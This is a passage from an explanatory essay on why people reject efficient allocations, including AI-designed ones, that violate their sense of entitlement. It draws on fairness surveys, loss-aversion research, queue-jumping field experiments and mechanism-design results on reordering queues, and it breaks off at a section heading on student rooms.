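# Why people reject efficient AI-designed allocations that violate their entitlements

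## Efficiency, entitlement and the decision to go along

An allocation is a decision about who gets what, when, or in which order, such as places at a school, landing times at an airport, or shifts in a warehouse. Computer programs can often find an allocation with a larger total benefit than the customary one. People sometimes refuse it anyway, and one suspected reason is that it takes something from a person who regarded it as theirs, as their neighbours often did too.

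In a simple example, ten people each have 20 units of some benefit. A coordinator (the person, body or AI system that proposes who gets what) offers a scheme that gives nine of them 5 more units and takes 15 from the tenth. Nine people would then have 25 units and one would have 5, raising the total from 200 to 230.

If no other scheme does better, this is the efficient allocation, the one with the largest total benefit. Economists often use a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency, under which no one can gain without someone else losing. If the old arrangement and the scheme are the only two options, both are Pareto efficient, since moving to the scheme hurts the tenth person and moving back hurts the other nine. But if the nine pay the tenth person 15 between them, about 1.67 each, the tenth is back at 20 and each of the nine still has about 23.33. Nobody has lost anything, so when such payments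 are possible, the old arrangement is not even Pareto efficient, though a place in a queue is much harder to divide and hand over than money.

The 20 units each person has are the baseline, the arrangement against which people compare a proposal, usually the one already in force. Individual rationality requires that no participant end up worse off than at the baseline. The scheme without payments fails this requirement because it leaves at least one participant with 5 units instead of 20. If payments are impossible and the coordinator insists on individual rationality, the ten people keep their current arrangement and forgo 30 of a possible 230 units. This 13 percent loss is the price of fairness, the share of the greatest possible total benefit that is lost by imposing a fairness rule.

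An entitlement norm is a shared belief that someone has a claim to a place, time or share, for instance because they came first or already hold it. It involves more than a baseline, since the tenth person could regret losing 15 units without thinking that anyone had wronged them. Because the belief is shared, some of the nine winners may object to the scheme on the tenth person's behalf, even though they gain from it.

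Legitimacy, by contrast, makes people more likely to go along. It is their acceptance that a scheme has the right to bind them, even when it leaves them worse off. Levi, Sachs and Tyler model it as a sense of obligation that leads people to comply with laws and regulations. A tenth person who thought the coordinator had the right to decide might give up the 15 units without compensation.

Individual rationality closely resembles the "participation constraint" in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for collective decisions among people with private information. The constraint requires that taking part leaves nobody worse off than staying out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes Leonid Hurwicz's 1972 proof that, in a standard exchange economy, no rule can satisfy this constraint, make honesty everyone's best policy and still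 reach Pareto-efficient outcomes. The survey also notes that English villages agreed to enclose open fields and drain marshes much earlier than French ones, arguably because French villages required unanimity. This may explain part of England's faster growth in farm productivity between 1600 and 1800.

### What people think they are owed

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) give the best-known account of entitlement in economic life in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*. Between May 1984 and July 1985, they surveyed randomly selected adults in Toronto and Vancouver by telephone. Each respondent heard at most five short stories about a firm's decision and rated each decision completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. Some stories had two versions that differed in one detail, and no respondent heard both.

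In the most famous story, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82 percent called this unfair or very unfair. A textbook economist would have little objection, since a higher price directs scarce shovels to the people who will pay most for them. Respondents did accept some price increases. When a grocer's wholesale cost for lettuce rose by 30 cents a head and the grocer raised the price by exactly that amount, 79 percent found it acceptable.

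Kahneman and colleagues explain the pattern with a principle of dual entitlement. Customers, tenants and workers are entitled to the terms of a "reference transaction", typically the last price, rent or wage, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. The firm may therefore raise prices to protect that profit, but it may not increase its profit by violating the other side's entitlement.

An entitlement belongs to a particular person and depends on that person's history. In one hypothetical case, a photocopying shop cut an employee's wage from $9 to $7 because unemployment had made workers cheaper, and 83 percent of respondents called the cut unfair. In another, the employee left and the owner hired a replacement at $7, which 73 percent found acceptable. The job and the pay were the same in both cases, but the replacement had never earned $9 there.

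Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, is part of the reason people reject efficient allocations that violate their entitlements. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955, meaning people weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains on average.

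Loss aversion cannot be the whole explanation, though. In another story, a shop finds one last Cabbage Patch doll, a toy then in short supply, and auctions it to the highest bidder a week before Christmas. Such an auction is one of the most direct ways to reach an efficient allocation, yet 74 percent of respondents called it unfair. When the story added that the proceeds would go to UNICEF, the figure fell to 21 percent, even though the winning bidder would pay just as much. The difference was who kept the gain, so a coordinator who keeps the surplus from a better schedule should probably expect a worse reception than one who gives it away.

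*Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat, 2019) collects later surveys from Switzerland, Germany, Russia and the United States that support the shovel result. One of them addresses the concern that people were reacting to the hardship of a snowstorm and not to the price rise itself. Among 72 students in Florida, 86 percent found a price rise unfair when demand had jumped because of hardship, and 69 percent still did when it had jumped for ordinary reasons.

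Snir, Levy and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test during the COVID-19 pandemic, reported in *Price Gouging or Market Forces?*. In late 2020 they asked 904 Americans and 1,043 Israelis about price rises of roughly 30 percent on goods such as face masks and chicken. When the rises followed higher demand, 56 percent of the Americans and 82 percent of the Israelis found them unacceptable. When they followed supply shortages, 46 and 68 percent did. The difference is in the direction that dual entitlement predicts, but it is modest, and most of the Israelis rejected even the increases that should be acceptable under that principle.

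Kahneman and colleagues argue that the reference point counts because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just. People can therefore come to defend terms they first resented. Herz and Taubinsky (2018), in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, tested this in experiments with 444 subjects, using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Before the game, some responders had spent 15 rounds in a market where two proposers competed for them and offers were generous. Others had spent 15 rounds competing with another responder for meagre offers. In the first round of the ultimatum game, the lowest offer that responders used to generous offers would accept was on average 36 percent higher than the lowest offer the others would accept. Fifteen rounds later, about half of the difference remained.

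People can come to feel entitled to something within about an hour, through market luck alone. But not every supposed source of entitlement has this effect. Earlier research found that proposers in the ultimatum game kept more for themselves when they had earned the role than when they had got it by chance. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three experiments with more than 1,250 participants, and none of them reproduced this result. The surveys are limited to firms and their customers or workers. A scheme that moves benefits between neighbours may provoke less anger, or a different kind.

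### A condition for complying

For comparing cases it helps to write the decision down. The following condition is bookkeeping for that purpose and not an established model. A person complies when

v − λ·max(0, r − v) ≥ d

Here v is what the scheme gives the person, r is what they feel owed, λ is the weight of the felt loss, and d is what defecting yields after any penalties. The middle term is zero for anyone who gets at least what they feel owed.

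For the tenth person, v = 5 and r = 20. Let λ = 1 and d = 2. On self-interest alone, the person would comply, since 5 is more than 2. Including the felt loss makes the left side 5 − 15 = −10, which is below 2, so the person defects. Setting λ to 1 is reasonable because it makes each unit lost below r count twice, which is close to the average that Brown and colleagues found.

The tenth person would comply only if λ were 0.2 or less. Penalties could also secure compliance, but they would have to lower d to −10. Compensation is gentler and need not be complete. Raising v to 11 makes the left side 11 − 9 = 2, which is just enough. This takes 6 units, whereas individual rationality would require 15, and the nine winners could provide the 6 by giving up two thirds of a unit each.

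The condition depends mainly on the assumption that refusing relieves the grievance. It subtracts the felt loss only from the payoff for complying, although a defector ends up with 2 and is even further from the 20 they feel owed. If the shortfall hurt equally in both cases, defecting would be worth 2 − 18 = −16, and the tenth person would comply despite the grievance. Ultimatum games give some support for the assumption. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, a majority of participants preferred nothing to an unfair $2 out of $10. If they felt owed half, their λ was above two thirds.

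The closest established model comes from Hart and Moore's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008). In it, two parties to a contract each feel entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. Each dollar of grievance causes a party θ dollars' worth of distress, with θ between 0 and 1. The party can relieve this distress by "shading", which means performing less well in ways no court can punish. For example, a caterer who feels shortchanged may skimp on the wedding cake or work to rule, which shifts the loss to the other party. If the tenth person could shade against the other nine, with θ = 1, a grievance of 15 would destroy half of the scheme's gain of 30.

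The evidence for the model is decent but incomplete. *Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence* (Hart, Fehr and Zehnder, 2011) found significant shading under flexible contracts, which leave room for disappointment, and much less under rigid ones. A later study, *Contracts as reference points: A replication*, found the same difference but no clear support for the theory's further claim that people accept contract terms as fair because competition set them.

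The condition has no term for legitimacy. When people comply even though the left side is less than d, legitimacy may be the reason, or the estimate of r or λ may be wrong. Because nobody observes r or λ directly, the condition is more useful for organising cases than for predicting them.

### Ways of not going along

Defection means any way of not going along with a scheme. It takes five main forms:

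- Exit: the person leaves or takes their business elsewhere. In the Canadian surveys 68 percent said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. In a small telephone survey that Eyster and colleagues cite, 52 percent of those who thought a new cash-machine fee unfair said they were likely to change banks, against 35 percent of the rest. Both figures are stated intentions.
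- Override: someone with the authority to set the scheme's recommendation aside does so.
- Misreporting: people give the coordinator false information about what they want or need. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences treats this as the central difficulty of mechanism design. A rule is strategy-proof if no one gains by misreporting their preferences under it.
- Rule-breaking: the person takes the old place, time or share regardless.
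- Organised protest: people combine to have the scheme withdrawn.

Shading is a borderline case on this list, because people who do only what the rules require break none of them. It is also the hardest to detect, since a coordinator who counts only departures and complaints could mistake a resentful workforce for a contented one.

### Which schemes and which cases

"AI-designed" covers three kinds of system here. Optimisation programs search a huge number of possible arrangements for the one that scores best on a stated goal. Learned rules are principles for dividing things that a system has inferred from data, such as people's votes. Staffing software recommends how many workers to assign to each job. Some of the cases involve no AI. They are useful because a program designed to maximise efficiency would propose much the same reordering, and because the entitlement is easier to isolate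 in them.

This section starts with waiting lines, where the entitlement norm is simplest: first come, first served. With queue places and student rooms, people also have the right to keep what they have. Adding this right makes exact results possible, including a proof that an ordered queue cannot be efficiently reordered under certain conditions. The next case is a fast boarding method that no airline uses, though entitlement may not be the obstacle. Landing slots in bad weather are a counterexample, because airlines accepted their reallocation.

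Boston's school plans are the closest case to a controlled comparison, because one team produced both a plan that the city accepted and a plan that it withdrew. In San Francisco, the city moved from optimised zones for school places towards a guaranteed seat nearby. At Amazon, managers override staffing software, so the refusal comes from inside the organisation that runs the scheme. The sharing rules that an AI learned from votes come closest to a machine designing the principle of division itself. The discussion after the cases covers whether people would have minded less if a human had proposed the same thing.

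## Waiting lines: why people defend an inefficient order

First come, first served takes no account of how much each person minds waiting. Deck, Kimbrough and Mongrain (2014), in *Paying for Express Checkout*, give the example of a crowded bakery where an office worker is buying pastries for an important meeting and a holidaymaker plans to eat one over the newspaper. Suppose the holidaymaker arrived just ahead, each order takes five minutes, and a minute's delay costs the office worker $1 and the holidaymaker 10 cents. If they are served in order of arrival, waiting for the holidaymaker's order costs the office worker $5. If they swap places, waiting costs the holidaymaker 50 cents, so the swap saves $4.50.

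The order of arrival can also be inefficient because some people take longer to serve. *First Come, First Served?* (John and Millum, 2020) gives the example of a shopper with a full cart, who needs five minutes at the checkout, ahead of a shopper with two items, who needs one. In order of arrival, they finish after five and six minutes, which adds up to 11 minutes. In the reverse order, they finish after one and six minutes, which adds up to 7.

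Both examples follow from the same calculation. Let person A stand ahead of person B, let c be each person's loss per minute of waiting, and let t be the minutes each takes to serve. If A is served first, B loses c(B) × t(A), and if B is served first, A loses c(A) × t(B). B should therefore go first whenever c(B)/t(B) is greater than c(A)/t(A). Allon and Hanany (2012) note in *Cutting in Line* that serving people in this order minimises the total expected loss from waiting, provided the server can tell who is who and is never idle.

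The bakery swap leaves the holidaymaker 50 cents worse off, so it fails individual rationality unless the office worker pays at least that much. Any payment between 50 cents and $5 would leave both better off. Yet people in line rarely trade places. Under certain conditions, no scheme of voluntary payments can produce the efficient order (see the next section).

### Reactions to intruders

In the spring of 1978, graduate students of the psychologist Stanley Milgram pushed into 129 lines at railway stations, betting shops and other places in New York. Each time, the intruder stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone, and faced forward. The intruder left after a minute, or sooner if anyone objected. Milgram and colleagues published the results in 1986, and the psychologist Jeremy Dean summarises them in *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers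 and Line-Cutters?*.

People reacted in only about half of the lines, even counting dirty looks, and they physically removed the intruder in 10 percent of cases. When two intruders pushed in together, the rate of objections rose to 91 percent. In other trials, two of the experimenters' confederates already stood in line just behind the point of entry and did nothing, and objections fell to 5 percent.

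An intruder delays everyone further back by the same amount, whether or not the people in between are passive. If people objected only to the lost time, two silent confederates should have made little difference. Perhaps the person directly behind the intruder is responsible for objecting, and others stay quiet if that person does. Milgram also thought that people had practical reasons to keep quiet, since challengers can lose their own place and a fight delays everyone. Silence is therefore weak evidence that people in a line consent to an intrusion.

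Rock fans provide better evidence that the grievance is about more than time. For *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) asked people waiting in overnight lines for good spots on the concert floor to imagine someone cutting in. *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* (Jarrett, 2008) reports that the fans were equally upset whether the intruder pushed in ahead of them or behind them. An intruder behind them takes neither time nor a place from them. In the previous section's condition for complying, v would equal r if both were measured in minutes or places, and the felt loss would be zero. To explain the fans' anger, r has to include something else, such as everyone following the same rule. However, these were devoted fans responding to imagined scenarios, and people who are upset may not act on it.

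### Buying a place

*A Market for Time* (Oberholzer-Gee, 2006) tested whether people object to line-cutting only because they aren't compensated for the delay. The field experiment offered randomly selected customers up to $10 to let a stranger cut in. Higher offers made people more likely to agree, as in a market. Most people agreed to wait longer, but only a small minority accepted the money.

Loss aversion alone doesn't easily explain this, because most of the people who gave up time could have taken cash for it. Oberholzer-Gee's explanation includes both an obligation not to exploit excess demand and a concern for efficiency. People probably treat a large offer partly as evidence of need. Someone who will pay $10 to save a few minutes is presumably in a hurry, which is a good reason to let them through but not to charge them. Respondents in the snow shovel survey applied much the same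 standard to a hardware store.

Oberholzer-Gee's customers also had a choice, whereas Milgram's students announced what they were doing. Being asked may explain much of the difference in how people reacted, but neither experiment separates the effect of asking from the effect of the offer.

El Haji and Onderstal (2019), in *Trading places*, compared two auctions for places in a laboratory queue. In the customer-initiated auction, each new arrival starts at the back of the line and offers one person after another money for their place. This protects the places of those already waiting. In the server-initiated auction, nobody owns a place. When a server becomes free, they sell the right to be served next to the highest bidder in the line and divide the payment equally among everyone still waiting.

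Participants rated the server-initiated auction as fairer than the customer-initiated auction, although El Haji and Onderstal suggested that people might think the opposite because the customer-initiated auction respects ownership of a place. Participants also tended to vote for the server-initiated auction when the winning auction would decide the order in which they could leave the laboratory. The two auctions raised efficiency by about the same amount on average, but neither came close to always producing the efficient order.

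This result counts against the idea that people treat a place in line simply as property. Perhaps participants liked the equal division of the proceeds, or preferred a single sale to a series of private bargains. But the vote was between two auctions and did not include first come, first served, so it shows only how people would like places to be sold if they are sold.

In the server-initiated auction, the same experiment found no noticeable endowment effect, which is the tendency to value something more because one has it. It did find a sunk-cost effect in both auctions, meaning that the time people had already spent waiting influenced their bids. Economists usually regard this as a mistake, since that time can't be recovered. But a person who has stood in line for half an hour may feel that they have already earned their place, and that losing it would force them to earn it again.

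Commercial priority lanes raise a further problem, because the money usually goes to the firm. *Paid Priority in Service Systems* (Frazelle and Katok, 2024) describes the backlash when Disney's American parks and the Killington ski resort in Vermont introduced such lanes in late 2021. Access to a single Disney ride could cost up to $20 a person, on top of admission, and angry customers called the programme corporate greed. Resistance at Killington was so intense that the owner published a letter defending the express lift lines and offered refunds before the lines opened. In the Cabbage Patch doll survey, people objected far less to an auction when the seller did not keep the proceeds.

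Frazelle and Katok then studied the choice in the laboratory. Participants with randomly assigned waiting costs could join a regular queue for free or pay for a priority queue. In one study they physically stood in line among the people they had overtaken, and in the other each participant played repeatedly against computerised agents. People with low waiting costs bought priority more often than the theory predicted, which made the reordering less useful because an impatient customer cannot overtake a patient one who has already paid. At the fee that was best for customers as a group, the priority queue reduced waiting costs, compared with first come, first served, by barely a third of the predicted amount.

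At high fees, people with high waiting costs also bought priority too often. Complaints about paid priority may therefore be a poor guide to whether people will use it. Frazelle and Katok also tested a version that gave part of the fees to people in the regular queue. It did not improve efficiency in the short term, but they suggest that a firm might adopt it to calm strong resistance. Whether sharing the fees would calm people is an open question, because the experiments measured purchases, not anger.

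Some people pay a stand-in to wait for them. If the stand-in joins at the back and later hands the place to the client, nobody behind is overtaken the way they would be by someone in an express lane. Businesses can still object. Franklin Barbecue banned professional spot-holders from its line, according to the headline of a 2015 news story cited in *Not All Lines Are Skipped Equally*, a study that used experiments to examine paid stand-ins and priority lanes. Such a ban makes sense if a line is partly meant to make the rich wait too.

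How a firm presents the choice may also matter. In a laboratory market, Deck and colleagues found that paid express checkout benefited shoppers because a competing store lowered its prices to attract the patient ones. They suspect, but did not test, that customers would still see a surcharge for hurried shoppers as elitist while welcoming an equivalent discount for patient ones.

### Serving the last to arrive

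First come, first served can waste time even when waiting is equally bad for everyone, because it rewards people for turning up early. *Strategic Behavior and Social Outcomes in a Bottleneck Queue* (Breinbjerg, Sebald and Østerdal, 2014) studies this with a three-player game. A facility opens in period 0 and serves one person per period. Each player starts with 480 points and loses 50 for every period that passes before service, plus another 40 for every period spent in the queue.

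If the players arrived one at a time, in periods 0, 1 and 2, nobody would queue and the average payoff would be 430. But under first come, first served, each player does best by arriving immediately. All three do so and wait one period on average, which lowers the average payoff to 480 − 50 − 40 = 390. Serving people in random order gives the same prediction. Serving the latest arrival first makes rushing less attractive, so arrivals should spread out and the average payoff should rise to 400.

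Breinbjerg and colleagues had 144 students in Copenhagen play a queueing game once under each of three rules. Under first come, first served, 79 percent arrived immediately, compared with 71 percent under random service and 40 percent under last come, first served. The median expected time in the queue was 0.79 periods under first come, first served and 0.29 under last come, first served. But some players arrived so late under the last-come rule that the delay cancelled out the benefit of a shorter queue. Median expected payoffs were 409 under first come, first served, 404 under last come, first served and 410 under random service, and payoffs under the last-come rule did not differ significantly from those under the other two.

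Half of the students rated the fairness of each rule before playing it, on a scale from −2 (strongly unfair) to +2 (strongly fair). First come, first served averaged 1.4, random service −0.7 and last come, first served −1.4. The other half rated the rules after learning their payoffs. They gave random service and last come, first served somewhat higher ratings, but ranked the three rules in the same order.

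The students would have lost little by rejecting the last-come rule, since its theoretical advantage was only 10 points and disappeared in practice. In other settings the rule has no advantage even in theory. *An Experiment on Behavior in Queues* (Baccara, Lee and colleagues, 2025) models people who can turn down an item and wait for a better one, as applicants for public housing might. Each person has two periods to find a match, and waiting itself does no harm. It is then better to serve the person who has waited longer, because only the newcomer will have another chance. If waiting did substantial harm, it would be better to serve the newcomer first. Before proposing to abandon first come, first served, a coordinator should check that it is inefficient in the case at hand.

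People are also less attached to queues than the Copenhagen ratings might suggest. In *Born to wait?* (Huang, Liu and Zhang, 2023), groups of five or seven competed for two or three appointments, either by queuing or by entering a lottery. Participants could earn money by counting dots, but not while queuing. This lost work was the largest loss under the queue, and the queue did not even give the appointments to the people who valued them most. When participants could choose between the two systems, most chose the lottery.

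People in Copenhagen saw random service as unfair, yet a lottery was popular here. Both results make sense if arriving first is what gives someone a claim to be served first. Random service ignores an existing order of arrival, whereas a lottery for appointments gives people no reason to arrive early. However, self-interest explains the lottery's popularity equally well, because the lottery left people free to earn more. Their choice therefore does not show that they considered it fairer.

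### The moral case for waiting one's turn

Philosophers have written little about whether waiting gives anyone a moral claim. John and Millum argue that waiting alone does not. Suppose the US government announces that it will distribute a scarce flu drug and that a commission will decide by the end of the week who gets it. Frightened people start lining up outside the building on Monday. John and Millum doubt that these people have gained any claim to the drug by lining up, because nobody had established that a line would count.

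Bus stops are another example. In most of the United Kingdom, boarding ahead of someone who reached the stop earlier is a serious breach of manners, while in many parts of the United States, people would be baffled if the first person to arrive insisted on boarding first. At a supermarket, most people would be outraged if a shopper with two items cut in front of their full cart, but they don't feel wronged when the same shopper uses the express checkout, even though it also delays them by taking up staff who could have served them.

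John and Millum argue that cutting in line is wrong because it violates a duty of fair play, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. People in a line restrain themselves so that everyone can avoid a scramble, and a person who cuts in benefits from their restraint without sharing in it. The duty applies only where a line already exists and is sufficiently just. Those who run a line have a related obligation, because setting it up commits them to the people in it. On this view, they may replace first come, first served with a better rule, but they have strong reason not to do so while people are waiting under the old one.

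John and Millum also think first come, first served is often a good rule to adopt in the first place. It requires no information about anyone's needs, and service can begin as soon as one person turns up. When people are alike, it also spreads the burden of waiting more evenly than any other efficient order. They imagine one donated kidney becoming available each day while two new patients a day join the list, all equally ill. In order of arrival, the first six patients wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third and fifth patients exchange kidneys, the waits become 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3 days. The total is nine days in both cases, but the sum of squared deviations from the average rises from 5.5 to 9.5.

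Standing in the same line also expresses equal status. John and Millum quote an account of government offices in rural eastern India, where poor women waited for hours or days while local political bosses walked straight in to see the official. If an algorithm sent some people ahead for good reasons that the others couldn't see, it could look much the same to those still waiting.

The defence weakens when people differ in relevant ways that the coordinator can easily find out. It also weakens when privileged people can get in line earlier, as when patients with better medical care join a transplant list sooner. John and Millum also do not think people deserve priority as a reward for a long wait, since it may only show that they had time to spare. The sunk-cost effect in the auctions suggests that some people in line feel otherwise.

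### Exceptions people already accept

Schmitt, Dubé and Leclerc (1992) ran a field experiment at the ticket counter in New York's Grand Central Station, with 30 observations in each of four conditions. Confederates either cut into the line or pretended to join a friend, who was also a confederate. When the person behind the intruder was last in line, 37 percent reacted to the plain intruder and 10 percent to the apparent friend. When two more people were waiting behind that person, the figures were 60 and 13 percent.

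The delay was the same in both cases, so most of the difference came from having an acceptable reason. That reason, joining a friend, has nothing to do with efficiency. A coordinator therefore cannot assume that people will accept an exception because it saves time, or that the exceptions they accept save any.

Letting urgent cases go first tends to be efficient, and Allon and Hanany give several examples of people accepting urgency as a reason to cut in line. Passengers about to miss a flight ask to go ahead at airport security, and a paediatrician in Haifa put up a sign asking patients to let more urgent cases through. But in lines for scarce goods, such as newly released iPhones, people reject all intrusions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected people's judgements of line-cutting in a range of scenarios. They treat the ban on cutting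 as a rule that people can decide to set aside, even in cases they have never met, and propose a way for AI systems to model such judgements.

Allon and Hanany explain these exceptions with game theory. They assume that everyone is sometimes in a hurry and that each person cares only about their own waiting. If people meet only once, those in line have no reason to let anyone in, and first come, first served is the only order that can last. If they meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, they can sustain the efficient order, because each expects to benefit from it later. Anyone who lies about being in a hurry may be found out, for instance if others later see them sitting in a restaurant. People keep to the arrangement because they would otherwise return to first come, first served, which would leave everyone worse off.

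This theory explains why a clinic's regular patients might tolerate exceptions that people in an overnight ticket line would not. It explains behavior among strangers less well, since most of Oberholzer-Gee's customers let in someone they had little reason to expect to see again. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017) offers a different explanation, that many people are "strong reciprocators" who cooperate with those who cooperate and punish those who do not, even when they gain nothing by it. That fits both the customers' generosity and the U2 fans' anger.

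Together, the experiments suggest that people are more likely to accept a reordering if the coordinator announces the rule before they line up, gives a reason that others can recognise and check, and lets everyone use the exception when their own turn comes. If money changes hands, it should probably go to the people who wait longer. It also matters who judges the need. Deck and colleagues point out that few people begrudge an emergency room for treating the most severe cases first, but customers would hardly let a baker rank them by how important their plans for the day seemed. People may object to a scheduling program that infers urgency from personal data for the same reason they would object to the baker.

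No single experiment tested this combination, and most of the evidence concerns a few minutes or a few dollars among strangers in New York and European laboratories. People behave differently at British and American bus stops, so results from one country may not apply to another. Higher stakes could make people more willing to give way to someone in real need, or much less willing to give up anything.

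Kidney allocation, where the stakes are very high, already departs from first come, first served. In the American system, as John and Millum describe it, patients earn points in proportion to their time on the waiting list, but those who are especially hard to match get priority when a suitable kidney appears. This exception is public, rests on medical tests and was in place before most of today's patients joined the list. Some very wealthy patients still seek an advantage by joining the lists in several parts of the country at once.

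## Queue places and student rooms: what follows when people may keep what they have

If people keep their places in line until they agree to sell them, a coordinator can reorder the line without force. In the bakery example, the right payment was easy to find because everyone knew what a minute's delay cost each customer. Usually only the customer knows this, and a customer selling a place has good reason to exaggerate it.

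Gershkov and Schweinzer (2006), in *When queueing is better than push and shove*, worked out how this affects a queue. In their model, several people are waiting for a service that takes one period per person. They all value the service at V, but each loses a different amount, θ, for every period until they get it. Someone who gets it in period k and pays p ends up with V − kθ − p. The efficient order serves people from the highest θ to the lowest. Each person's θ is known only to them, but everyone knows how likely the different values are.

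The coordinator asks people for their θ and then announces an order and a set of payments, subject to three conditions:

- Honesty is each person's best policy as long as the others are honest too.
- The payments sum to zero, so no outsider adds or removes money.
- Nobody expects to end up worse off than at the baseline. This is individual rationality in a slightly weak form, because it concerns what people expect when they know their own θ but not anyone else's. Someone can still lose in a particular case.

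If the baseline is first come, first served, or any other fixed order such as a list of appointments, no scheme can meet these conditions and always produce the efficient order. This holds for two or more people and any continuous distribution of waiting costs. If the baseline is a random order, in which everyone has an equal chance of every place, there is always a scheme that does both.

A computer can easily sort people by waiting cost, but even better software would have to rely on people to report those costs, and they may gain by misstating them.

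### Why the person at the front is the difficulty

Suppose two people are in line. The one in front loses 0.2 per period of waiting and the one behind loses 0.8, so swapping them saves 0.6. The person in front can only sell their place and gains by overstating their loss from waiting, while the person behind can only buy and gains by understating theirs. If both misstate their losses enough, the swap doesn't happen.

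A coordinator can remove both temptations by letting each person's report affect whether the swap happens, but not the price that person faces. The buyer then pays the seller's cost, 0.2, and the seller receives the buyer's cost, 0.8. Neither can gain by lying. But the seller receives 0.6 more than the buyer pays, and somebody outside the line has to supply that 0.6, which equals the total gain from the swap.

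Gershkov and Schweinzer's condition confirms that no cleverer scheme gets round this. Suppose every waiting cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For two people, the efficient order is achievable only if the following expression, added up over both of them, is zero or less:

∫₀^θ\* s² ds − ∫_θ\*^1 s(1 − s) ds

Here θ\* is the waiting cost at which a person has least to gain from the scheme, because their average place under it equals their baseline place. For the person in front, θ\* is 1, since only someone with the highest possible cost can count on staying first, and the expression is 1/3. For the person behind, θ\* is 0 and the expression is −1/6. The sum is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, which is above zero, so the condition fails. An outside subsidy of 1/6 would be just enough to fix this, but that equals the whole expected gain from putting two such people in the right order.

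If a coin toss would otherwise decide who goes first, both people expect to wait one and a half periods, and θ\* is 1/2 for each. The sum becomes 2 × (1/24 − 1/12) = −1/12, so the condition holds with room to spare. It holds because neither person knows yet whether they will buy or sell. Someone who overstates their cost to get a better price as a seller may instead end up buying the first place for more than it is worth to them.

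Gershkov and Schweinzer also describe an auction that produces the efficient order from a random baseline. People bid for each place in turn, and the highest bidder takes it and pays their bid, which the others share equally. With two people whose waiting costs are uniformly distributed, each does best to bid a third of their own cost if the other does the same. The people in the example would bid about 0.07 and 0.27, and the higher bidder would go first and pay the other 0.27. Whatever their waiting cost, each person gains at least 1/24 on average compared with a coin toss.

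Most people who already hold the first place would object to the same auction. A person in front whose waiting cost is 0.8 would usually have to pay 0.27 just to stay there. Anyone in front with a waiting cost above about 0.18 would be better off refusing.

### Older results about buying, selling and sharing

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves a counterpart to the impossibility for queues. It considers one seller and one buyer, each of whom privately knows what an object is worth to them. If the ranges of possible values overlap, no voluntary scheme without a subsidy can ensure that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. Reordering a two-person queue is the same problem, with the front place as the object.

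The possibility result corresponds to the one in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987). Partners who jointly own an asset can always efficiently transfer it to one of them, who compensates the rest, as long as no partner owns too large a share. In a random queue, everyone effectively owns an equal share of the first place, whereas in an ordinary queue one person owns all of it.

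For a two-person queue, we can calculate how strong one person's claim can be before it rules out the efficient order. Suppose that if either person rejects the scheme, the order is decided by a lottery that favours whoever arrived first. The efficient order is achievable as long as that person's chance of winning is no more than about 79 percent. One person can therefore have a considerably stronger claim to go first than the other without blocking an efficient trade, but a guaranteed first place would block it.

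Gershkov and Schweinzer mention such a lottery as a solution, but somebody has to impose it. A person who arrived first and now holds a 79 percent chance has already lost something, even if the later trade is voluntary. The Copenhagen students who rated queueing rules also thought random service unfair. A coordinator would do better to announce the lottery before anyone lines up, because John and Millum's objection to changing the rules on people already waiting would then not apply.

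The theorem rules out a perfect voluntary scheme, but an imperfect one can still achieve much of the possible gain. For uniform values, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best voluntary scheme makes the trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In a simple procedure that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the two-person line, only 56 percent of the worthwhile swaps would take place, but these are the more valuable ones and account for 84 percent of the possible gain. Letting people keep their places would therefore lose about 16 percent of what reordering could achieve.

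The efficiency loss can also be zero. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, because nobody's value lies close to the price. A queue might resemble this if everyone in it were either in a hurry or free all afternoon. But the impossibility result applies again if intermediate values have even a small chance of occurring.

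Laboratory evidence fits the milder reading. *Efficiency in Queuing Under Decentralized Mechanisms* (2022) compares three ways for people to change places in a queue. Requests for a voluntary swap and reputation points each improved the order only modestly. Take-it-or-leave-it offers of money improved it a good deal, even though everyone was free to refuse.

The auctions that El Haji and Onderstal tested allow a rough comparison between strong and weak rights. Their server-initiated auction, in which nobody owns a place, closely resembles the one Gershkov and Schweinzer designed. It should have done better than the auction that protected people's places, but the two did about equally well. New people kept arriving during the experiment, a case the theorem does not cover. Still, how people actually bid may matter more than the last 16 percent.

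Trading places also changes who gets the money. Gershkov and Schweinzer point to Britain's National Health Service, where private patients often use the same doctors and facilities as public patients but pay the provider to be treated sooner. If private patients had to buy places in a single queue, the money would go to the patients whose wait they lengthened, and any patient could refuse to sell. Gershkov and Schweinzer leave the ethics aside, but many people would object to selling places in a hospital queue even if every sale were voluntary. The objection has less force for airport landing slots, which Gershkov and Schweinzer also suggest, because the owners are airlines. *Trading Time in a Congested Environment* proposes a similar scheme for ordinary service lines, with compensation for anyone who moves back, on the ground that priority queues violate people's property rights over their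 waiting spots.

### Student rooms and the fear of losing one

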